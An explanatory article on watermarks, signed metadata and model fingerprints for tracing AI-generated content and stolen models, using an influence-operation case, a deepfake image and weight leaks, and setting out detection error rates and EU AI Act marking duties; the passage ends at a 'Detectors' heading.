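# Watermarks, model fingerprints and accountability for AI misuse

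## What it takes to hold someone accountable for AI misuse

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell from human work. The company that supplies such a system, called the provider, can hide a mark in the system's output. A developer that suspects someone has copied its model can test the suspected copy for signs that it was derived from the original. Both are provenance mechanisms, techniques that link content or a model to its origin. Regulators, newsrooms and AI companies hope to use them for accountability, which means finding the person behind a harmful use of AI and showing that this person did something wrong. Knowing the origin is only part of what an investigator needs, and how much it helps depends on the kind of harm.

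### Three cases

In September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a small weekly newspaper in Florida, printed an opinion column about the war with Iran by Ervin Hoskins, a freelance writer who did not exist. Mina (2026) recounts in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that Hoskins was one of seven invented authors through whom an Iran-based influence operation placed almost 100 articles in online publications. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made the operation public on 8 October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two campaigns it had disrupted. The operation aimed to push anti-American narratives, according to Langmoen's account of OpenAI's findings in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*.

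In a hypothetical case, a woman finds an AI-generated sexual image of herself online and wants to know who made it and who posted it. Proving that the image is synthetic would not resolve her complaint. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the evidence that survives as pictures and videos circulate, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe that misuse of a person's identity can do harm even when the fake is imperfect.

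In the last case, a chatbot's owner presents it as their own work, but another developer suspects that it runs on stolen weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe two similar incidents in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model. The same year, the team behind Llama3-V acknowledged building the model on another group's work without credit, and withdrew it. Other suspicions have not been confirmed. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) presents statistical evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE "may" derive from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B.

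### Five questions in order

An investigator in any of these cases has to answer the following:

1. Did an AI system produce or alter the item?
2. Which model did it?
3. Who was running that model: which company's service, or whose private copy?
4. Which account gave the instructions?
5. Which person did something wrongful?

Output attribution is the usual name for the work on model, provider and account.

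In the Hoskins case, evidence that answered one question about responsibility did not answer the next. Сизов (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, reports that OpenAI's public verification tool identified the author photograph beside the column as the product of OpenAI's own tools. This shows that AI was used for the photograph and points to a provider, but it establishes nothing about the column, since a real columnist might well use an AI-made portrait. Linking the articles to ChatGPT required internal information from OpenAI, which attributed them to users who wrote their instructions in Persian. OpenAI judged that a commercial organisation had probably run the campaign for hire. A prosecutor would have to look for the name of whoever was responsible in payments, contracts or testimony.

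The column was deceptive because its author was invented and its sponsor concealed, and no mark in the text could have revealed either. According to Mina, the operators used ChatGPT to revise English-language articles, which honest writers working in a second language also do. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a paper on work that people and AI produce together, similarly argues that provenance can establish that AI took part, but people and institutions must decide whether its role was acceptable and who must answer for the result.

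With the intimate image, the hardest step is linking the account to a person. A provider's records can connect a request to an account, but Jia and colleagues warn that people share accounts, that intruders break into them, and that the person who publishes an image may not be the one who generated it. The woman in the example may therefore have to pursue both the person who generated the image, whom only the image service can trace, and the person who published it, whom only the platform where it appeared can trace. Even good evidence about the tool cannot show whether she consented.

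The suspect chatbot obviously uses AI, but it is hard to establish which model it derives from. Two chatbots may answer alike because one runs on the other's weights, or because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, distinguish distillation from direct theft and from unauthorised redistribution. A true copy may also be licensed. In the Mistral leak, even identifying the model with certainty would not have shown who released it, because the uploader was anonymous. The model turned out to have leaked through an employee of a partner company that had early access. Xu and colleagues describe the release as inadvertent, which bears on whether it was theft.

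Jia and colleagues propose stopping at the narrowest level of attribution that the evidence justifies and stating what access made the conclusion possible. A finding that an image came from a particular provider's tool is useful, provided nobody takes it to identify the customer who used the tool.

### The tools

A watermark is a pattern that a provider puts into content during or just after generation. People cannot perceive it, but software can detect it with a key, the secret value that determines the pattern. Some watermarks also carry a payload, which is extra information such as an account number. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that video has plenty of room for a payload, but text usually has too little for a strong personal mark.

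Signed metadata is a note attached to a file that states how someone made it, with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later change to the note. The main standard is C2PA Content Credentials. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the terms for signed metadata in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Code encourages providers to record the name of the system, the company and the time, and permits a model version number as well. Ordinary reposting can strip the note from the file. Even when the note survives, a valid signature authenticates only what it contains and can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

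With stored output records, the provider keeps a log of what its system produced, or a hash (a short digital summary) of each item, and later checks whether a disputed item matches. Under the Code, these records are an optional supplement and cannot satisfy the law by themselves. The Code also expressly creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts.

A model fingerprint identifies a model instead of a picture or a text. It is a feature of the model's weights or behaviour that its descendants tend to share. Some fingerprints arise by themselves in training, and developers plant others.

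The Code uses the word "fingerprint" differently from Xu and colleagues. In the Code, fingerprinting means perceptual hashing, which reduces a picture or recording to a compact description that still matches after someone has altered the file. This is a kind of stored output record, and it could help with the intimate image. It would not help with the suspect chatbot, because there the developer needs a signature of the model itself, which is what Xu and colleagues mean by a fingerprint.

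### Planted marks and guesses from style

Someone has to add watermarks and signed metadata to content. Forensic detection, as the Code calls it, needs no mark and instead guesses whether content is AI-generated from word choice, image texture or the small flaws that generators tend to leave. As Susser and colleagues explain, AI developers make this kind of detection harder by training their systems to produce output that nobody can distinguish from human work, whereas a provider that watermarks its output helps the detector by planting a signal for it to find. Because the provider chose the pattern, a checker can often calculate how frequently unmarked content would show it by chance. Style-based detection offers no comparable guarantee, because a person may happen to write in the same style as a model.

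Style-based detectors perform unevenly on images. In results compiled by Jia and colleagues, a detector called FatFormer reached 98.2% accuracy on one standard test set and 76.7% on another. Several established methods recognised only between 0.1% and 46.3% of fakes that had been re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen. The drafters of the Code did not consider forensic detection mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements, though they allow providers to offer it as an extra for content that has lost its marks.

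A style-based detector is useful because it needs nobody's permission and can be applied to content from systems that never marked anything. A missing watermark proves little, because the content may come from a person or from a provider that does not mark its output, or the mark may have been lost after the content was generated.

None of the tools can identify the wrongdoer, so the table covers only the first four questions.

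| Tool | Was AI involved? | Which model? | Whose service or copy? | Which account? | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Yes, if the mark survives | If the mark is specific to the model | Usually the provider that holds the key | Only with an account payload | The provider, to plant the mark and offer a detector |
| Signed metadata | Yes, if still attached | If recorded | If recorded | Not normally | The provider, plus every editor and platform that handles the file |
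| Stored output record | Yes, for that provider's output | If the record includes it | Yes | If the provider links records to accounts | The provider, to keep and search the records |
| Model fingerprint | Not its purpose | Yes, or a related model | Only if each copy has its own planted fingerprint | No | The original developer, and someone with access to the suspect model |
| Style-based detector | A probability | Sometimes, among models it has learned to recognise | No | No | Nobody |

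Investigators often lack cooperation from AI providers. IPTC notes that a fact-checker who does not know which system made an image has to upload it to each provider's checker in turn. Even then, the fact-checker cannot tell whether the image came from a provider that has no checker.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most of these tests return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a match. A false positive is a match on unmarked content or an unrelated model. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked items or unrelated models that the test flags. A false negative is a marked item or a copied model that the test misses.

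A simplified text watermark shows the trade-off between wrongly flagging unmarked text and missing marked text. Suppose the provider has a secret list of half the words in the language, and its system favours those words when it writes. In 100 words of unmarked text, about 50 will be on the list by chance. In marked text, assume each word has a 65% chance of being on the list, independently of the others. If the detector reports a match at 60 or more listed words, it will wrongly flag about 2.8% of unmarked passages and miss about 12.5% of marked ones. Raising the threshold to 65 reduces the false positive rate to 0.18%, but the detector then misses about 45% of marked passages.

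Both error rates fall as the text gets longer. With 400 words and a threshold of 230, both are below 0.2%. For the same reason, the European Commission's Code exempts passages of under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The right threshold depends on what happens after a match. A false positive rate of 2.8% is acceptable for a newspaper editor deciding which contributors to telephone, but too high for a university deciding whom to expel. Jia and colleagues likewise say that a detector score good enough to send an item for review may be far too weak for a public accusation. The chance that a flagged item was wrongly flagged also depends on how common marked items are among those tested, so it is not the same as the false positive rate.

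### Where the positions part

The European Union's approach is to mark all AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the Code as voluntary, but the Code sets out how companies can meet mandatory duties in the AI Act. For most images, audio and video, it asks for two layers of marking so that anyone who comes across the content can check, without using account records, whether a particular company's system made it.

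*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a protocol for tracing AI agents, programs that act online on someone's behalf, to the accounts behind them. When an agent misbehaves, the protocol uses planted signals called canaries to let authorised parties and the vendor recover the session and account involved. Without such a link, a victim may learn which company's product did the damage but nothing about the customer who directed it.

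WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works with video, does not want the marks to identify people. It objected that a draft of the Code addressed privacy for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata, the most widely applicable of the three. It expected companies to disagree about what counts as personal data in that metadata, regardless of what general data protection law requires. The final text encourages signatories to leave out privacy-sensitive information when they add detail to the metadata.

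Susser and colleagues would mostly measure AI use across populations instead of testing individual items. They compare this to wastewater testing, which lets epidemiologists track a disease through a town without diagnosing anyone. A university could similarly measure how much of its students' work comes from AI and change how it sets assignments, without charging any student with misconduct because of a detection score.

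Much of this disagreement is about facts that people can test. If anyone who wants to hide can remove a mark, tracing will mostly catch careless people, whereas a population estimate can tolerate some missing marks. If matches sometimes point to the wrong person, the errors do the most harm in schemes that name accounts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, are a problem for every position, because a user can run one with no watermark and no account. Other disagreements are about values, mainly who may look up the identity behind a mark and how long a provider should be able to do so. In the case of the suspect chatbot, people also disagree about whether a fingerprint match shows theft or only a relationship between two models that a licence might explain equally well.

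## The case for marking all AI output, and how the marks work

Most generative AI output harms nobody, so a rule that providers should mark all of it needs a justification. The main one is that a provider has to mark content before it leaves its system, when nobody knows which content will matter later. The people behind Ervin Hoskins, for example, asked ChatGPT to revise English prose, so a provider that marked only the output of suspicious requests would probably have let those articles through unmarked.

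*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) argues that other ways of recognising a provider's output have serious drawbacks. To search for a match among everything its model has written, a provider would have to store every user's conversations. Style-based detectors need no stored copies, but their accuracy is uneven and they may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers. A watermark detector needs only the text and the key, and the provider can decide in advance how often it should flag unmarked text.

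Watermarking also takes little computing time. When Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind added their watermark to Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the time needed to generate each token rose from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, an increase of 0.57%.

An investigator who finds a watermark match knows which company to ask for records. In *SynthID-Image*, a description of Google's image watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) stress that detecting AI-generated content is different from establishing where it came from. Even a perfect AI detector would usually leave the source unknown.

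The companies making this case have reservations about the rules. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) supports marking on Google's behalf but warns that overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures could make it harder for people to find the context they need. This concern applies less to hidden marks, because readers never see them. The case for hidden marks depends instead on whether they work as well as their designers hope.

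### Favoured words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary (typically 50,000 or more), then draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. Text watermarks alter that draw.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published the scheme on which much later work builds. The secret list of half the words in the language, described earlier, is a simplified version of it. In the real scheme, the list changes with every token:

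1. The software applies a hash function to the previous token, which gives a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. In the secret version of the scheme, the key goes into this calculation too.
2. The number determines how the software splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list contains a fixed share of the tokens, written γ.
3. The software adds a bonus, written δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.
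4. The model draws the next token from these altered probabilities.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If two words were equally likely and only one is green, the model now picks the green word about 88% of the time. If a red word had a probability of 99.9%, the model still picks it more than 99% of the time. The scheme therefore mostly affects choices where more than one word was likely.

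To check a text, the detector rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many tokens fall on their list. It doesn't need the model. In a text of T tokens by someone who knows nothing of the lists, about γT tokens should be green by chance. If g is the number actually found, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The formula's denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count normally strays from its average. If a passage has 200 tokens and the green list is half the vocabulary, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the passage has 130 green tokens, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high. With 115 green tokens, z would be only 2.1, and roughly one unmarked passage in 60 would score as high.

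These probabilities come from the bell curve, which only approximates the true distribution of the count. The exact chance of 130 or more green tokens is about 0.000013, or one in 75,000. The difference doesn't matter here, but *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* also reports that z-scores can produce more false positives than expected. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) replaces z-scores with tests that use the true distribution.

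Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on news-like text from OPT-1.3B, a small model by today's standards. They counted any z above 4 as a match, which should wrongly flag about three unmarked passages in 100,000. The detector found 98.4% of marked passages of about 200 tokens with a bonus of 2, and 76.7% with a bonus of 1. A larger bonus makes the mark easier to find but can distort the writing.

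The experiment used only about 500 passages per setting, too few to confirm the tiny false positive rate directly. The figure depends on the assumption that tokens in human text land on the green list independently, like coin tosses, and repetition can break that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name forty times collects forty green tokens from a single toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this by counting each repeated phrase once. A provider can control its false positive rate only if it handles details like this correctly.

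### A tournament between words

The favoured-word scheme slightly changes how the model writes. Suppose a model gives one word a 70% chance and another 30%, and each word has an even chance of being green. With a bonus of 2 for green words, the likelier word's share falls to about 65% when averaged over all possible lists. A company selling a writing tool would not want this distortion.

SynthID-Text, the scheme of Dathathri and colleagues, can avoid it. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a random-looking number called a seed. It uses the seed to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. The model then draws several candidate tokens according to its ordinary probabilities, and these compete in pairs. The token with the higher score for that round wins, and ties are broken at random.

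Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", the tournament has two rounds, and the model draws four candidates: "grey", "overcast", "grey" again and "wet". "Grey" comes up twice because the model considers it the likeliest word. The seed gives these scores:

| Word | Score for round 1 | Score for round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 0 |
| overcast | 1 | 1 |
| wet | 0 | 1 |

In round 1, "overcast" beats the first "grey" by 1 to 0. The second "grey" ties with "wet" at 0, and a random choice sends "grey" through. In round 2, "overcast" beats "grey" by 1 to 0, so the model writes "overcast". If the preceding four words were different, the scores would be different, and "grey" might well win.

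The detector later computes the same seed from the same four preceding tokens and looks up the scores of the word it finds there. "Overcast" scores 1 and 1, an average of 1. If a person had written "cold and wet" instead, "cold" would score 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. A single word isn't enough to tell whether text is marked, so the detector averages the scores over every token and every round. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average higher.

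Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Sampling the candidates for 30 rounds would take more than a billion draws per token, but software can calculate the result directly from the probabilities. A 200-token passage then yields 6,000 scores. If these behaved like independent coin tosses, the average for unmarked text would fall within about 0.013 of 0.5 in 95% of cases, so even a small upward shift would stand out. More rounds help only up to a point, because each round leaves less randomness in the choice of token, so later rounds add less.

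The tournament doesn't change the model's overall preferences because the scores don't depend on what the words mean. Before anyone knows the seed, each of the four candidates is equally likely to win, so "grey" still wins as often as the model would have chosen it. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* gives the example of a word with a 70% chance, which the key still selects about 70% of the time. This holds when each match has exactly two competitors. Matches with more competitors give a stronger mark but reduce quality somewhat.

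Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are as good as random for the players, but someone who knows pi can recognise their source from the record afterwards. Claude, Anthropic's model, uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

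### Does the writing get worse?

Google tested whether watermarking affects the quality of responses to real users. It sent a random share of queries in its Gemini chatbot to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller controlled study, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

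This is good evidence that ordinary users do not notice the mark. It is weaker evidence about literary style, which few people judge with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. 404 Media, a technology news site, attacked Anthropic for describing choices such as "overcast" or "grey" as low-stakes, arguing that word choice matters to anyone who writes. It does matter, but an unwatermarked model also uses a random number to make such choices, so the objection is to letting a language model choose the words at all.

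The version of SynthID-Text that Dathathri and colleagues used has a drawback that the ratings could not detect. They acknowledge that it preserves the quality of each answer but somewhat reduces the variety between answers. The same few words combined with the same key always produce the same scores, so separate answers that contain those words favor the same next words. A person who asks one question would not notice this, but someone who asks for a hundred product names might.

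### Text that leaves little choice

A text watermark works only where the model could reasonably have written something else. In the first round of a SynthID-Text tournament, when two different words compete, the winner has a score of 1 three times in four, because it has a score of 0 only if both words do. If both candidates are the same word, the winner has a score of 1 only half the time, just like unmarked text. The expected score is therefore 0.625 when two words are equally likely, but 0.505 when one word has a 99% probability, which is almost indistinguishable from chance.

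Factual writing has many positions where the next word is largely fixed, which leaves little room for a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Computer code has to be exact to run, so the mark survives mainly in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their detector failed mostly on text that gave the model little choice of words, often where it had memorised a person's writing and reproduced it almost word for word.

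Text watermarks are harder to detect in short passages, which contain fewer word choices to carry the mark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's test results for its text watermark, textGrain. When set to flag 1% of unmarked passages, the detector found about 80% of marked psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. OpenAI described the detection rates for mathematics as "substantially lower".

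That is much weaker than the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported at the same length, even though OpenAI's detector was allowed several hundred times as many false positives. The schemes and texts differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the gap is that modern models leave less room for a mark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further.

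These limits matter for accountability because much harmful text is short or exact. A threatening message may have 30 words, and a malicious program may allow hardly any variation in its code. A watermark works far better in a long fabricated newspaper column.

### Marks in images

Most pixels in an image can change slightly without anyone noticing, so images have much more room for a hidden pattern. Designers can add the pattern while the model is generating the image or afterward.

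SynthID-Image, Google's system, adds the mark after an image is generated. One neural network, the encoder, alters the finished image imperceptibly. Another, the decoder, checks images for the alteration without needing the original or the prompt. Gowal and colleagues chose this design because it works with any image generator, so a company can change its generator without designing a new watermark. The drawback is that altering a finished image could spoil it. The researchers relied mainly on human judges to check for visible damage because they found automated quality measures unreliable.

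A watermark built into generation instead influences the random choices that produce the picture, such as the random noise many image generators start from. Some of these methods have been mathematically proven not to lower quality. But they can make the pictures less varied, much as SynthID-Text can make separate answers more alike, and they have to be adapted to the particular generator.

Designers have to trade quality against durability and the amount of information in the mark. A visible logo could be large, sturdy and detailed, but an invisible mark has to survive compression, resizing and colour changes while staying too faint to see. SynthID-Image carries a payload as well as a signal that the mark is present, and Gowal and colleagues describe using it to serve different models, users and deployments.

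The claim that designers can control the error rate has a different basis for images. With text, a designer can calculate how often random scores would produce a match. There is no such formula for a neural decoder, so its designers run it on many unmarked images and use the results to set the threshold. Gowal and colleagues compared systems at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A rate measured this way is reliable only for images like those tested.

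### How signed metadata works

C2PA Content Credentials record an image's origin without changing the picture. When a system creates an image, its software writes a record called a manifest, which can state what tool made the file, when, and what edits followed. The software adds a hash of the image, a value that changes if the image does, and then signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key that only the company holds.

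Anyone with suitable software can check the result. The software recalculates the hash to see whether the image still matches its manifest, and uses the company's public certificate to confirm that the signature is genuine. It also checks whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer, since anyone can sign a file with a certificate they made themselves. If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program can add a new signed entry that refers to the old one.

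The signature does not keep the record attached to the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ordinary events that can lose or break the record, even if no one intends it. A screenshot, for example, is a new picture that contains no reference to the old file.

For this reason, the European Commission's Code combines signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. OpenAI uses both on its images, explaining that metadata can carry a detailed history, while a watermark holds much less but is more likely to survive a screenshot. When its public checker finds neither, OpenAI does not conclude that the image came from somewhere else.

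### Who marks what in December 2026

Google has the longest record of marking at scale. It announced SynthID for images in August 2023, extended it to text and video in May 2024, and open-sourced the text tool that October, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. Information Age describes SynthID as present in most of the text, images, audio and video that Google's AI generates. Gowal and colleagues counted more than ten billion marked images and video frames by October 2025. maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool* repeats a later Google figure of over 100 billion images and videos. Massin lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading the technology.

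OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to images in 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026. Its supported audio has carried SynthID since July. For text it chose textGrain, which it said matched or outperformed the alternatives, including SynthID-Text, in its own tests, though it published no figures for that comparison. On 5 October OpenAI announced that eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex, would carry the textGrain mark in the European Union within weeks. Customers who build on OpenAI's models through its API can turn the mark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

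Anthropic goes further by marking text worldwide. It announced the watermark in August 2026 for future models and has since added it to older ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, 19 models now support it, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark applies in Anthropic's own products and, for nearly all of these models, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Image files that Claude creates in supported formats also carry C2PA metadata.

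The difference in reach puzzled Raschka, who writes about machine learning. A text watermark requires no retraining, so a provider should be able to apply it to European users alone. A correspondent replied that a provider cannot know where a text will end up. Anthropic's own explanation is that it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. OpenAI's rollout suggests that a regional limit is feasible, but it means that an American user's unmarked text can circulate in Europe.

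Anthropic warns that six older watermarked models (Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Haiku 4.5, and Opus 3) may not reliably watermark their text if a developer changes any of three sampling settings. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, while top-k and top-p limit those choices to the most likely words. Developers change these settings for many ordinary reasons, so unmarked text from one of these models is no sign that anyone was trying to hide something.

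### Who can check

A mark can provide a first lead only to people who can check for it. Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's public checker, and Anthropic offers a free tool that reads the credentials on Claude's files. But Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people cannot test text for Claude's mark.

Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups may apply for access, and so may some businesses that have to verify marks on their own Claude output. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. A small newspaper like the Port St. Joe Star could probably ask Anthropic for access, but a reader who doubted one of its columnists could not check the text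 themselves.

There are decent reasons for caution. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that a provider offering a public detector for a secret watermark would need to monitor its use, because unlimited queries can help someone learn the pattern. OpenAI cites the danger of missed marks and false positives. At the 1% false-positive rate in its published tests, checking a million human-written passages would produce about 10,000 false matches. The stricter threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used would produce about 30, but would miss more marked text.

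The restrictions weaken the argument from controllable error. A provider can choose its false positive rate, but outsiders have to trust that it chose well and measured correctly. According to Every, Anthropic has not published the scoring thresholds for Claude's watermark. OpenAI has promised to open-source its text technology and add detail to its technical report, which would let others test more of its claims.

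Although SynthID is widely used, investigators do not yet have a single test for all AI content, because companies can use the same technique with different keys. Investigators cannot use Anthropic's key to tell whether another company's model wrote a text, so a fact-checker still has to try each provider's detector in turn.

### What a match with Claude's watermark means

Anthropic claims only that a watermark match indicates Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. A match cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and Anthropic's help page says a match is "not fully conclusive" even as a sign that Claude processed the content.

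The strength of the mark in a text depends on how many of the words Claude chose. If a writer asks it to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the corrections may be too few for the mark to be detected. A translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, although the ideas and argument belong to the original author. An article that Claude translated for an honest foreign correspondent could therefore give a stronger match than propaganda that it only proofread. People may also cut, extend or combine texts after Claude has finished with them.

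Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation, and the company says nobody could recover such information from the key. OpenAI's text detector likewise reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark. Linking a text to an account would require a different kind of payload or a search of the provider's records.

Anthropic also says that a match does not settle who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it. The absence of a match does not show that a person wrote the text, since it may come from a Claude model that did not yet carry the mark.

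## What the EU AI Act and other laws ask of marks

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate or manipulate, and to give people a way to detect the mark. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems in their work, to tell their audience when they publish a deepfake or certain kinds of AI-written text.

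The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 sets out how companies can comply with the Act's transparency duties, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain whom the duties cover and what is exempt. The Commission approved the guidelines on 20 July, and they are now available in 23 languages on its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

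### Who has to mark and who has to label

A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. This applies even if the system is free or the company is based outside the EU. A firm that retrains another company's image generator and sells the result under its own brand becomes the provider of a new system. An open-source licence doesn't remove the duty, but someone who publishes only a model, without a working system around it, falls outside Article 50.

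Under the European Commission's guidelines, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark as its label, because viewers would need software to find it. Under the Code, deployers can use a free icon built around the letters "AI" for visual content, and should put a short spoken notice at the start of a fake recording.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include a person who could plausibly exist. On that reading, the portrait of the invented columnist Ervin Hoskins was probably a deepfake. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone.

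AI-written text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, the deployer can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to examine the substance and check the facts, not just the spelling. A European newspaper that properly edited a column like Hoskins's could therefore print it without an AI label.

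The people who sent out the column would be in a different position, because an operation that places articles for a paying client is acting professionally. The guidelines also extend the duty to deployers outside the EU who foresee an audience inside it. But an operation that invents its authors is unlikely to label its articles honestly, so the labelling rule mainly lets the authorities add a charge against someone they have already found.

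People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label under the Act. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes and posts them on social media. In the hypothetical case of the woman who finds a sexual image of herself online, the image service would have to mark the picture, but a former partner who made it at home would not have to label it. He could still be guilty of a crime under national law, because the exemption covers only deployers' duties under the AI Act. A platform that merely hosts the picture is not a deployer either. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to.

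### Output that needs no mark

Article 50(2) exempts providers from marking the output of systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission's examples include grammar correction, light stylistic polishing and translation. Providers must still mark summaries, as well as rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

This distinction matters for influence operations like the one behind Hoskins, which used ChatGPT to revise its articles. The law would require a mark if the model rewrote the argument, but not if it only corrected the grammar, however deceptive the article was. Providers can mark more than the law requires, as Anthropic does by watermarking Claude's translations.

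Source code is exempt too, including comments that form an integral part of it, so a provider has no duty under Article 50(2) to mark a malicious program that its model generated. The guidelines also exempt strictly technical material that never leaves a company and some real-time content that nobody records, such as scenes in a video game. A further exception covers systems authorised by law for detecting or prosecuting crime. Because of these exceptions, an investigator who finds no mark cannot assume that a provider broke the law.

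### Dates and fines

Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The extension did not cover the visible labels that deployers must provide. Nobody has to go back and mark AI content generated before August, but a deployer who now publishes an older AI-written text must label it if it falls under Article 50(4).

These dates will complicate investigations for years. An unmarked image generated in September 2026, for example, may have come from an older product that did not yet have to mark its output.

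A provider or deployer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with €4 million in turnover risks at most €120,000. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model.

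Anyone who believes a company has broken Article 50 can complain to these authorities. The woman in the hypothetical case could report an image service that failed to mark its output, and the service might have to pay a fine. But the fine would be for the missing mark, and the complaint might never reveal who made the picture.

### What the Code adds

The law requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Code turns these four requirements into measures that engineers can implement. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

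The Code's two layers, signed metadata and a watermark, apply to images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Text in a chat window has no file to carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for text above the Code's 200-token minimum. A system sealed inside a product, such as a car's navigation system, needs only one layer if its output cannot leave the product. The European Commission also lets a company replace the two layers with a single technique if the company proves that it works at least as well.

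The Code is more cautious about stored output records, which are optional. A company that keeps them under the Code must record only outputs, let users control what it logs and how long it keeps the data, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose.

A record kept on these terms could confirm that ChatGPT had produced a particular paragraph. It would have been much less useful for finding the people behind Hoskins, because OpenAI identified them partly from instructions written in Persian, and the Code's records contain no instructions. An operator who expected trouble could also use the controls to keep as little as possible. Providers may hold other records for other lawful reasons, but the Code does not ensure that those records exist.

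#### Detectors

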